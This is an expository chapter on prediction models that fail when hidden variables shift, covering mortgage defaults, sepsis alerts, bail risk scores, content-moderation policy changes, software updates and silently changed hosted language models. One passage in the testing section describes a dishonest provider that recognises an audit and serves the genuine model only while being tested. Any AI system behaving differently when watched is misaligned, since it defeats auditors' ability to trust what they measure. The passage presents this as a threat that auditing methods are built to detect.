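Falling house prices, an obvious rival explanation, cannot easily explain the errors on loans issued up to 2004. Falling prices can lead to default because borrowers who cannot keep up their payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the house has become worth less than they owe. But the two-year window for these loans had closed by the end of 2006, and national house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

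For later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. No forecaster could have known this figure at the time, so house prices explain more in this test than they could in a real forecast. With yearly refitting, the average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for loans from 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for loans from 2006. About half of the error remained, and it was still larger for low-documentation loans.

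Not all of that half should be attributed to lost soft information. The refitted models learned the effect of house prices mostly from years in which prices rose, so they may have underestimated how many people default when prices fall. State averages also hide slumps in particular cities. The data included only loans that lenders had sold and did not show what share of its loans each lender sold, so the main evidence is a comparison between years, and many things changed over those years.

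Rajan and colleagues consider some other explanations for the default model's errors. Securitization made money cheaper for lenders, who may have knowingly accepted riskier borrowers. Lenders should then have charged those borrowers more, which would have spread out interest rates at a given credit score. Instead, the rates converged. Borrowers may also have found ways to inflate their credit scores temporarily. But scores dropped soon after the loan more often among borrowers with high scores, while the model's errors were largest among those with low scores.

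Studies that compare loans within the same period give mixed results. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that loans sold to private investors did worse overall than similar loans that lenders kept. Among adjustable-rate mortgages to prime borrowers, who have good credit records, the sold loans became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. But in the baseline estimates for subprime mortgages, the sold loans defaulted less often. The most direct comparison therefore does not support the account of Rajan and colleagues in the market they studied. It does not refute their account either, because in their theory chance determines which loans a lender sells, and when a lender stops screening, both the loans it sells and the loans it keeps are worse.

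The evidence from credit scores is also in dispute. Economists had found that borrowers with scores just above 620, a common cut-off for selling loans, defaulted more often than those just below it. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman replied that the number of mortgages jumps at 620 but the share that lenders sold does not, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*.

The default model clearly failed, and it failed worst where the theory predicted. How much of the failure came from lost soft information is much less certain.

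All these figures from Rajan and colleagues come from their January 2009 draft. The published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), also finds that a model fitted when lenders sold few loans underpredicts defaults once they sell many. It adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. This fits the theory, because the interest rate used to reflect what the loan officer had found out, which made it a proxy for the hidden variable. Once lenders set the rate from the reported characteristics alone, investors learned little from it that they didn't already know.

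### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Some changes are obvious as soon as they happen. In early 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations and began admitting patients with COVID-19. Many US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff when a patient appears to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

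| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The departure of healthier patients explains only part of this increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The remaining patients must also have become more likely to trigger one, presumably because more of them were seriously ill.

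At the University of Michigan, nurses' complaints about the number of alerts revealed the change before outcomes did, and the hospital switched the alerts off within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. There was no similar early warning with the mortgage model, because its predictions stayed low and the defaults took up to two years to arrive.

But Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring their accuracy. The extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were in real danger, or they may have been false alarms, if the virus produced the same recorded signs as bacterial sepsis without the same risk. Correct alerts would point to covariate shift alone and false alarms to concept shift as well, but the number of alerts would rise in either case. Wong and colleagues also point out that even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals designed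 their response to the alert around bacterial infections.

### Changes in how people keep records

A model can also fail when patients and their treatment stay the same but staff record them differently. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. The new system used different codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that had learned to use item 211 would receive no value for it for any new patient.

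Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on models that predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of records. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. They did this once with the 181 original codes and once after clinical experts grouped the codes into 68 concepts, so that, for example, the old and new codes for heart rate were treated as the same input. The table gives the largest fall in AUC from 2003, the first test year.

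| Model | Original codes | Grouped into concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The software change was a hidden variable only in a weak sense. No input named the system in use, but the pattern of empty codes revealed it. This did not help the models, because they had no training data from the new system when the switch came. Most of them did not recover quickly even after retraining, though GRU-D began to improve after about two years of new data. The experts' grouping worked because it identified different codes that meant the same measurement, information the old records did not contain. Automatic grouping by the codes' written descriptions helped the logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but not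 the other two models.

Most researchers who use these records could not have discovered the problem. The public version of the database disguises the dates to protect patients' privacy, so researchers train and test their models on a random mixture of years. The random forest with the original codes had an AUC of 0.82 when tested this way. When Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years and tested it only on later patients, its AUC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year.

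New codes are easier to spot than a decline in how carefully or honestly people fill in a field that keeps its name and format. Mortgage records may have contained errors of this kind. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) compared what investors were told about mortgages with a second set of records on the same loans. They found that some disclosures misstated whether the borrower would live in the house, and some misreported second loans on the same property. If a second loan is undisclosed, the borrower owes more against the house than the loan-to-value ratio suggests. If such errors became more common, the same recorded ratio would have meant a higher risk, even if loan officers had kept collecting soft information as before.

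## Changes in rules and in how they are read

A new rule can change what happens to people. If a court starts texting defendants before their hearings, more of them will turn up. A new rule can also change only the correct label for the same facts. When a website bans a kind of joke it used to allow, the correct label for those jokes changes from "allowed" to "banned".

In symbols, let z be everything that happens in a case, and let r be the rule that turns z into a label. The chance of label y for a case with inputs x is

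P(Y = y | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every z for which r(z) = y

Court reminders and any rule that alters people's incentives change P(z | x). The ban on jokes changes r. In both cases, the correct prediction for the same inputs changes.

How useful the old records remain depends on which kind of change occurred. If only r has changed, people can relabel old cases, provided the records contain the facts the new rule refers to. The bank whose regulator redefined default as 30 days of missed payments could relabel past loans if it had kept the payment dates. Nobody can do this for court reminders, because no old record shows whether a defendant who missed a hearing would have come after a text message.

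### Risk scores from before bail reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Judges often set bail, a sum of money the defendant must put up to be released, and many poor defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay it. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, which adds up points for facts such as age and previously missed hearings. The score's developers use past cases to estimate how often people with each score miss a hearing or get into new legal trouble before their case ends.

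*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 draft by Koepke and Robinson, calls many pretrial risk estimates "zombie predictions". They argue that courts tend to adopt the scores alongside other reforms that lower the risks the scores describe. In a New York City experiment, for example, text reminders cut missed hearings by 21%, or by 26% when they contained more information. A score based on cases from before the reminders estimates how likely people are to come to court without a reminder.

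Release rules may matter too, because even a short time in jail can make people lose a job or a home and make them more likely to offend later. Koepke and Robinson cite an analysis of Harris County, Texas, which estimated that releasing everyone given the lowest bail, $500, would have sent 40,000 more defendants home between 2008 and 2013. As a group, they would have committed an estimated 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours. If a county stops jailing such people, a score based on its old records will overstate their risk.

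An overestimate could also help cause the outcome it predicts. A judge who sees a high score may impose a curfew and regular check-ins on a single mother who only needed a phone call to remind her of her court date. If these demands cause her to miss a hearing, the score will look correct.

### Predicted and observed rates

Results from several places that had reformed bail allow a rough test. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool sorts defendants into four categories. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases, separately scores the risk of a missed hearing and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6. The Colorado figures below come from Koepke and Robinson. Those for Cook County, which includes Chicago, come from The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. Those for Bernalillo County, which includes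 Albuquerque, come from Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (2024).

| Place and period | Outcome | Lowest score: predicted, observed | Highest score: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2014 | Missed hearing | 5%, 5% | 49%, 23% |
| Mesa, Colorado, 2014 | Missed hearing | 5%, 7% | 49%, 15% |
| Bernalillo, 2017–2023 | Missed hearing | 10%, 11% | 40%, 45% |
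| Denver, 2014 | New offence | 9%, 4% | 42%, 20% |
| Mesa, Colorado, 2014 | New offence | 9%, 11% | 42%, 28% |
| Cook County, 2017–2018 | New offence | – | 55%, 24% |
| Bernalillo, 2017–2023 | New offence | 10%, 8% | 55%, 30% |

At the highest scores, predictions of new offences were much too high everywhere, as Koepke and Robinson would expect, while those of missed hearings were too high in Colorado but slightly too low in Bernalillo County.

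In Bernalillo County, another new rule seems to have raised the share of defendants who missed a hearing. The share was 19.7% in cases from before the pandemic, 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterwards. Severson and Ferguson attribute the increase mainly to a March 2022 order in which the state's supreme court required extra status hearings for defendants who were not in jail. More hearings give defendants more chances to miss one, so the share can rise even if defendants are just as reliable. A defendant with a 7% chance of missing any given hearing has a 1 − 0.93³ = 20% chance of missing at least one of three hearings and a 1 − 0.93⁶ = 35% chance of missing at least one of six. However, the order cannot explain any increase before March 2022, and the 33.5% figure is based on cases from only a few weeks of 2023.

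Even where the predictions were too high, bail reform may not be the reason. Colorado's new bail law dates from May 2013, but Denver's rate of missed hearings in the highest category was already 20% that year and did not fall in 2014. Reminders alone can't explain the gap either, because a 26% reduction would lower the predicted 49% only to 36%, still well above the observed 23% and 15%.

Overfitting is a plausible alternative explanation in Colorado. The tool's developers chose its 12 questions from 177 variables, using data on about 2,000 defendants. Choosing from so many variables with so little data tends to exaggerate the differences between people, which makes predictions too high for high-risk defendants but not for low-risk ones. The predictions for missed hearings roughly fit this pattern. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the PSA, which was developed using 750,000 cases.

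Observed rates also include only people whom judges released. In Cook County, more than half of high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges presumably released those who seemed safest. Case length affects the rates too, because someone free for 50 days (the median in Bernalillo County) has less time to commit a new offence than someone free for a year.

Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) also studied Bernalillo County in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* and found that 29% of released defendants with the highest new-crime score faced a new charge. The two studies share several years of cases, so this result does not independently confirm the 30% in the table. Moore and colleagues point out that charges are an imperfect measure of crime, since victims do not report every crime and not every charge is justified. The county uses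 the PSA only for people accused of felonies, while most places use it for lesser charges too.

The result can depend on what counts as a missed hearing. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, examined 3,386 Colorado cases from 2015 and 2016, after the reform. Given how many defendants fell into each category, the tool's original figures imply that 24% would miss a hearing. In fact 30% did, so the tool underestimated the risk. But only 20% missed a hearing and received a formal sanction, such as an arrest warrant, so by that measure the tool overestimated the risk.

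The new-arrest rate was 29%, slightly higher than predicted. Applying Denver's 2014 rates to the same mix of categories would give only 12%. Denver supplied 45% of the cases, so the two sources probably count new offences differently. Terranova and Ward also found an AUC of only 0.54 for each outcome, so the tool ranked defendants barely better than chance. Reminders that cut everyone's risk by a quarter would not explain the low AUC, because they would leave the ranking of defendants unchanged.

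Koepke and Robinson's mechanism is therefore credible, and the New York experiment directly supports part of it. The predictions for new offences at high PSA scores were much too high. But these comparisons cannot show how much of the error came from reform, and the extra hearings in New Mexico show that a new rule can raise a risk as well as lower it.

### Food stamps and state eligibility rules

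Rules also differ between places. Food stamp rules, for example, vary by state. Suppose a household earns $3,000 a month, the income limit is $3,500 in one state and $2,500 in another, and 60% of eligible households like this one claim. The true claim rate for such households is then 60% in the first state and zero in the second. A model trained on equal numbers of these households from each state, without data on which state each one is in, predicts 30% and is wrong by 30 percentage points in both.

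Accuracy partly hides this error. If the model has to answer yes or no, it answers "no" in both states and is right 70% of the time, while a model that accounted for the limits would be right 80%.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained models to predict which households with a child had received food stamps in the past year. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower in a region that was not in the training data. Different rules may have contributed, but the households differed too. Gardner and colleagues note that real shifts almost always mix several kinds of change.

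When the rule is public, developers can make it an input. If the model received each household's income as a percentage of the state's limit, it could make sensible predictions for a state not in its training data, as long as eligible households there were about as likely to claim as those in the states it was trained on.

### When only the correct label changes

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, define the correct label in a way that makes its dependence on policy explicit. The policy in force at time t is pₜ, and the correct label for post x under that policy is y⁽ᵗ⁾. A new policy can add labels or move the boundaries between them. For a model f that stays fixed,

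accuracy at time t = P( f(x) = y⁽ᵗ⁾ )

The new policy changes the correct answer y⁽ᵗ⁾, but the model's answer f(x) stays the same, so accuracy can drop suddenly even if users keep posting the same things.

One can estimate the drop in accuracy in advance. Suppose the new policy changes the labels of a share c of posts, and the model used to be right on a share a of posts, both among those whose labels change and among the rest. The model is now wrong on every relabeled post it used to get right, so its new accuracy is at most (1 − c)a + c(1 − a). If the policy changes 20% of labels and the model used to be right 77% of the time, its accuracy falls to about 66% or less.

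Lu and colleagues tested this situation with 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from RedNote, a Chinese social network owned by their employer. Twenty professional moderators labeled the posts as safe or as low, medium or high risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, while the posts themselves stayed the same. The table shows precision (of the posts given a label, the share that deserve it) and recall (of the posts that deserve a label, the share that get it), averaged over the four labels.

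| Method | Original policy: precision, recall | Revised policy: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 50%, 50% | 46%, 46% |
| General model with examples that keep their old labels | 65%, 65% | 54%, 54% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77%, 77% | 65%, 66% |
| Fine-tuned model with policy text and retrieved examples (Class-RAG) | 80%, 79% | 66%, 66% |
| CaseLaw, with updated labels | 85%, 84% | 83%, 83% |

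The fine-tuned model's recall after the revision is almost exactly what the formula gives for a model that goes on applying the old policy. (Average recall is not quite the same as accuracy, so the match is only approximate.)

CaseLaw, the researchers' own system, stores 40,000 past posts with their labels, finds the 16 most similar to a new post, and takes a vote among those that are similar enough. After a policy change, the operators correct the stored labels and leave the models unchanged. This worked well, but it required new labels from moderators, about 8,000 of them if the revision affected the stored posts as often as other posts. Fine-tuning the other models again on those labels might also have restored much of their performance.

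### The same text, applied differently

The revision in that experiment was an explicit change to the policy. Moderators can also start to apply a policy more strictly without any change to its wording, perhaps after a public complaint or a new training course. This changes the correct label, meaning the decision the platform would now make, just as much.

Gaps between written rules and practice are easy to find. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had marked as harmful, they judged 16% acceptable. Of 1,000 unmarked posts that closely resembled those, they judged 35% harmful. Some of these differences must be mistakes or posts that Bluesky missed. The figures cover practice at only one time, so they don't show whether it changed.

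Readers can also interpret the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave the full policy to two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. The models usually agreed, but when they didn't, they tended to cite different rules. For some posts, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions and labelled the post safe. Two human moderators, or the same moderator in two different years, could differ in the same way.

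Court data come closer to showing a departure from written guidance. New Jersey's framework converts risk scores into recommended conditions of release. According to Koepke and Robinson, it was expected to recommend release without conditions for 27% of defendants and detention for 5%. In 2017, 7.5% were released without conditions and 18% were detained. Judges may have been stricter than the framework, but the scores may also have been too high, or more defendants than expected may have faced serious charges.

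None of these studies follows the same reviewers over time. A platform could measure a change in practice directly by mixing old posts into its moderators' queue without showing the earlier decisions. It would also need to know how often two moderators agree in the same month. If they agree on 92% of posts, but today's decisions match last year's on only 80%, ordinary disagreement does not explain the 12-point gap. Lu and colleagues checked their moderators against each other, but they required new labels unless agreement exceeded 95%, which would tend to remove differences in interpretation from the data.

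### Giving the model the current policy

One remedy for a changed policy is to put its latest version in the model's prompt. On Bluesky posts, this worked about as well as giving the model examples of past decisions. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 with written instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts in this test were harmful, so the two results are effectively equal. With examples, the commercial models took about three times as long to run and cost about three times as much. Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% over bare definitions.

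On RedNote, however, the model given only the policy text did worse than the one given outdated examples, even after the revision. Four grades of implied hostility are probably harder to convey in words than a choice between safe and unsafe. The old examples were also still correct for the 80% of posts whose labels had not changed.

Earlier training can also limit how far a model follows the text in its prompt. Class-RAG had the policy in its prompt and still lost as much as the ordinary fine-tuned model. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard, a version of a general model trained to detect unsafe content, scored 0.14, while the general model scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

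A model that follows its prompt perfectly still cannot detect a change that nobody has written down. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators use for threats, intolerance and rudeness. If those moderators became stricter, the prompt would stay the same, and so would the model's decisions. Recent decisions would reveal the change only once moderators had made enough of them, and until then older examples would bias the model towards the previous practice.

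Written rules are even less useful when a rule changes what people do. A prompt can include the fact that a court now sends reminders, but finding out how many more people come to their hearings requires outcomes from after the change or an experiment like New York's.

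## Changes in software, tools and the models behind an interface

Software follows rules too, and an update can change them. Most programs rely on functions that other people maintain, such as one that adds up a list of numbers. When a program calls one of these functions, the result can depend on which version the computer runs. With the call as the input X and the result as the outcome Y, the version is a hidden variable if the call doesn't specify it.

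### New names and new behaviour

Some updates change a tool's interface but not what the tool does, which is called interface drift. For example, the maintainers of a calendar tool might rename the field "date" to "start_date". The caller can see this change in the text that explains how to use the tool, so it is not a latent variable shift. An update does cause a latent variable shift if the interface stays the same but the calendar tool begins to read 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, because the same call now produces a different result.

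In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how interface drift affects language models. They gave the models tasks that required a tool call, then reworded the tools' descriptions, renamed fields and added similar tools to the list. The original tools still worked as before. On one set of 300 tasks, the accuracy of their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 76% to 71%. Adding just one similar tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while rewording the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 and renaming the fields by 0.7.

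A validator that compares each call with the tool's current list of fields could detect 20 of the 22 failures that drift caused in this set and all 45 in a second set. When the researchers sent the validator's error messages back to the model, it corrected 19 of the 22 failures in the first set and 33 of the 45 in the second. A validator would not catch the error in the calendar tool that swaps days and months, because 03/04 is still a valid date.

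### Repairs that run but return wrong results

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in how software behaves. It covers 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, in Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs on servers) and in the database SQLite. It has 73 tasks, including seven controls that no change affects. Each task starts with a short program that met a requirement under the old version. The task is to repair the program so that it meets the same requirement under the new version.

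In 34 tasks, the update causes an explicit error, for example because a function no longer exists. In 25, the change is silent, meaning that every call succeeds but the result differs. Language-model agents detect a plausible wrong value far less often than an error. In the other seven tasks, no available repair meets the requirement.

One silent change affects Python's sum() function. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and the old sum() let the small rounding errors build up. The new version tracks these errors and corrects the total. This could affect a bookkeeping program that uses sum() to check old entries against the totals in a ledger.

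| Entries | Total from old sum() | Total from new sum() |
|---|---|---|
| 12.50 and 7.25 | 19.75 | 19.75 |
| Ten entries of 0.10 | 0.9999999999999999 | 1.0 |

The new total is more accurate, but it no longer matches the figure that the old version wrote in the ledger, so the program reports a discrepancy in accounts that nobody has changed. Adding the entries one at a time fixes this because it reproduces the old total. Switching to another high-precision function does not, because it also returns 1.0. Both repairs return 19.75 for the first list, so a test on that list cannot distinguish them.

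Chen and colleagues wrote several possible repairs for each task, ran all of them, and used hidden inputs to decide which were correct. They then measured how many wrong repairs would pass a check that developers could run before release. When the check used only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. This fell to 6.5% when the researchers added one edge input to each task, an unusual case chosen from the release note (the maintainers' description of what changed). The check with the added input rejected only 1% of the correct repairs. For silent changes alone, the share of wrong repairs that passed fell from 57% to 8%.

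### Why typical inputs miss the change

The old and new versions of a tool often agree on most inputs. Let D be the set of inputs on which they differ. A test that uses no input from D gets the same results from both versions, however carefully it checks them. If a share q of typical inputs belongs to D, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the change is

P(all n tests miss the change) = (1 − q)ⁿ

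With q = 0.1%, a hundred tests miss the change 90% of the time, but a program that makes 10,000 calls a day would receive about ten changed results daily. A single test input from D would have revealed the problem, so the release note is useful because it describes which inputs are in D.

As in the lubricant example, a hidden change does no harm on inputs where the hidden variable has no effect. Typical inputs are often like this, so a program can pass its tests and still fail in use.

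Some silent changes affect typical inputs. In Python, an enumeration gives names to a set of values, so a program can use Priority.HIGH instead of 3. After the update, certain enumerations print as 3 instead of Priority.HIGH, and a check on almost any input reveals this. But in 18 of the 25 silent tasks, the old program still passes the check on typical inputs even though it no longer meets the requirement. It fails that check in all 34 tasks with explicit errors.

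An edge input tests only one point in D, so a repair can pass it and still be wrong nearby. Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 also passed the edge input. Some used a limit that was slightly off, and others failed in a part of D that the edge input did not test.

Testing repairs on more inputs helps catch wrong ones, and a language model can write these inputs. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note and the requirement, without seeing the program. On the original menu, these inputs let through 7.0% of wrong repairs, almost as few as the researchers' own edge inputs. Of the 297 harder repairs, 10 passed both the edge input and the model's inputs. Inputs from two smaller models worked less well.

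The model was less reliable at deciding which old results the new program still had to reproduce. The researchers asked it to mark the inputs whose old results no longer applied. Discarding those inputs raised the share of wrong repairs that passed from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model had marked many of the inputs that revealed the change.

### When models write the whole program

Choosing from a menu is easier than writing a program, so in a further experiment three models wrote complete programs, with four attempts at each of 52 tasks. The table's last column covers all attempts, and the other columns cover only wrong programs that ran without error on the typical input.

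| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Passed with edge input added | Attempts that released a wrong program, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 52% | 11% | 12.0%, 2.9% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65% | 11% | 22.6%, 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71% | 48% | 8.2%, 5.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the edge input caught a smaller share of them (48%, down from 71%). Perhaps a stronger model handles the case that the release note describes and makes its mistakes elsewhere. The drop could also be due to chance, because the model's 23 wrong programs involve only nine documented changes.

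The models also wrote their own tests with expected results, but these tests were often wrong. Those from gpt-oss-20b rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs. Developers can avoid this by running the old program under the old version and using its results as the expected ones, as Chen and colleagues did for the edge inputs.

The 6.5% figure reflects well-chosen edge inputs, and may be better than most developers would achieve. The researchers wrote the tasks, the edge inputs and the hidden inputs themselves, and they kept an edge input only if it exposed the fault in the unrepaired program. The 41% figure depends on which wrong repairs are in the set. With a larger set, it fell to 28% because most of the added repairs failed visibly.

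An AI audit also objected to the rules for what counts as a correct repair in 34 of the 73 tasks, and found them too strict in 20. Three people, including the first author, reviewed 40 of the tasks for strictness and upheld none of the 11 strictness objections the audit had raised about those tasks. Removing the disputed checks did not change any verdict, but the audit's other objections remain unresolved. The study did not test any web services.

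### What can change behind a model's name

An edge-case test requires a description of the change and the old version's results, and users of a hosted language model may have neither. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and a user's program sends text and the model's name to it through an API (application programming interface). The answer depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the software and hardware that run it. It can also depend on default settings and on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider may add without showing them to the user. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

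Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to changing models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these versions were openly presented as different. The comparison therefore could not show whether a model had changed while its name stayed the same.

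Anthropic, a provider, published better evidence in September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run the company's Claude models. One fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third could remove the most likely next word from consideration. Users were requesting the same models by the same names throughout.

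Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Such problems are easy to miss when they affect only some requests. If Claude answered 90% of questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones (invented figures), sending 16% of requests to the wrong servers would reduce overall accuracy to 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 70% = 86.8%. That 3.2-point drop would be easy to dismiss, because chance alone typically changes the difference between two 500-question evaluations by about 2 points. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the drop would be only 0.16 points.

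The fault affected some users much more than the average suggests, because after one request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. An evaluation run on separate servers would have missed the routing fault. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Changes to settings and instructions can also affect results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained this in a notice to users. An update that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, instead cleared it at every later turn, so the assistant no longer had a record of why it had made earlier edits. Finally, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to limit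 the length of the assistant's messages. Weeks of internal tests found no problem, but a broader set later linked the line to a 3% drop on one evaluation. By then, according to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with a modified system prompt. Grok's developers blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

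### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Users can look for changes in a model by sending it the same prompts at different times. Since a model's answers vary by chance, users need a statistical test to compare them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to companies that resell access to well-known models. The models one reseller offered as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. A reseller that passes could still be serving a different model, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

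A dishonest provider might also recognize a test and use the genuine model only during the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose queries are hard to identify as a test. The method compares the hosted model with an authentic copy on the tester's own computer, so it works only if the tester can obtain the weights.

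To keep frequent testing cheap, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the model only the letter "x" and ask for one token, which is a word or part of a word. Their method uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return. These fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages over many requests. In experiments, it could detect a single step of further training.

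The researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They had no independent record of when the models changed. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the tokens themselves, and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If a model gives tokens A and B the scores z_A and z_B, their probabilities have the ratio

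P(A) / P(B) = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose T is 0.01 and the scores are equal, so that each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises z_A by 0.05, the ratio of A to B becomes e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and B almost never appears. If A's score had already been higher by 2, A would have appeared practically every time both before and after the change. Prompts that produce near-ties are therefore useful in the same way as edge inputs in software tests, because a slightly different model gives a visibly different answer to them.

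The researchers monitored 53 endpoints with this method for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

These tests detect whether a model's outputs have changed, but not whether they have become worse. New hardware could trigger a detection without affecting the quality of the answers. A user who wants to know whether a change matters still needs to test the model on their own task.

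### What pinning a version fixes

Developers often pin a version, which means they specify exactly which one their program should use. This works well for software on their own computers. A program that keeps the old version of Python will keep getting the old results from sum(). But pinning only postpones the problem, because old versions eventually stop receiving security fixes.

Pinning a hosted model means requesting a specific version, often one with a date in its name. The provider still controls everything that runs under that name.

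| What changes | Example | Does pinning the model version help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral | Only while the provider keeps serving that version |
| The software or hardware that runs the model | Claude Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers | No |
| A product's settings or system prompt | Claude Code's limit on message length | No, but developers can avoid the product and call the model directly |

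The last row reflects the April 2026 changes to Claude Code, which did not affect programs that used Anthropic's API directly. The first row shows that a version number in a model's name does not rule out changes, since the Mistral model's name ended in "v0.3".

Pinning may still reduce the number of changes. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no changes in a dated version of GPT-4o from OpenAI, but detected one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. This is weak evidence because the comparison has only one endpoint on each side, and different companies run them.

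Developers who download a model's weights and run them on their own computers have more control, because they also decide when to change the software and hardware. Those who rely on a hosted model can instead keep a set of difficult cases from their own application and rerun them regularly and before any planned version change. They need to save the current model's answers in advance, because they may not be able to get them once the provider replaces the model.

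## What monitoring without outcomes can and cannot detect

A bank may wait two years to learn how a loan turned out. Fraud teams may wait 30 to 180 days to find out whether a payment was genuine, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. In the meantime, they have only the inputs and the model's predictions, so they often monitor those for signs of trouble.

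### Why an alarm on the inputs can fail

An alarm on the inputs is a rule that takes a batch of them and either goes off or stays silent. Let R be the set of all batches that set it off. Then

false-alarm rate = P(batch is in R)

detection rate = Q(batch is in R)

where P again describes the source and Q the target. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs as it was, P and Q give every set of batches the same probability. R is one of those sets, so the two rates are equal. It makes no difference how the rule works or how large the batches are.

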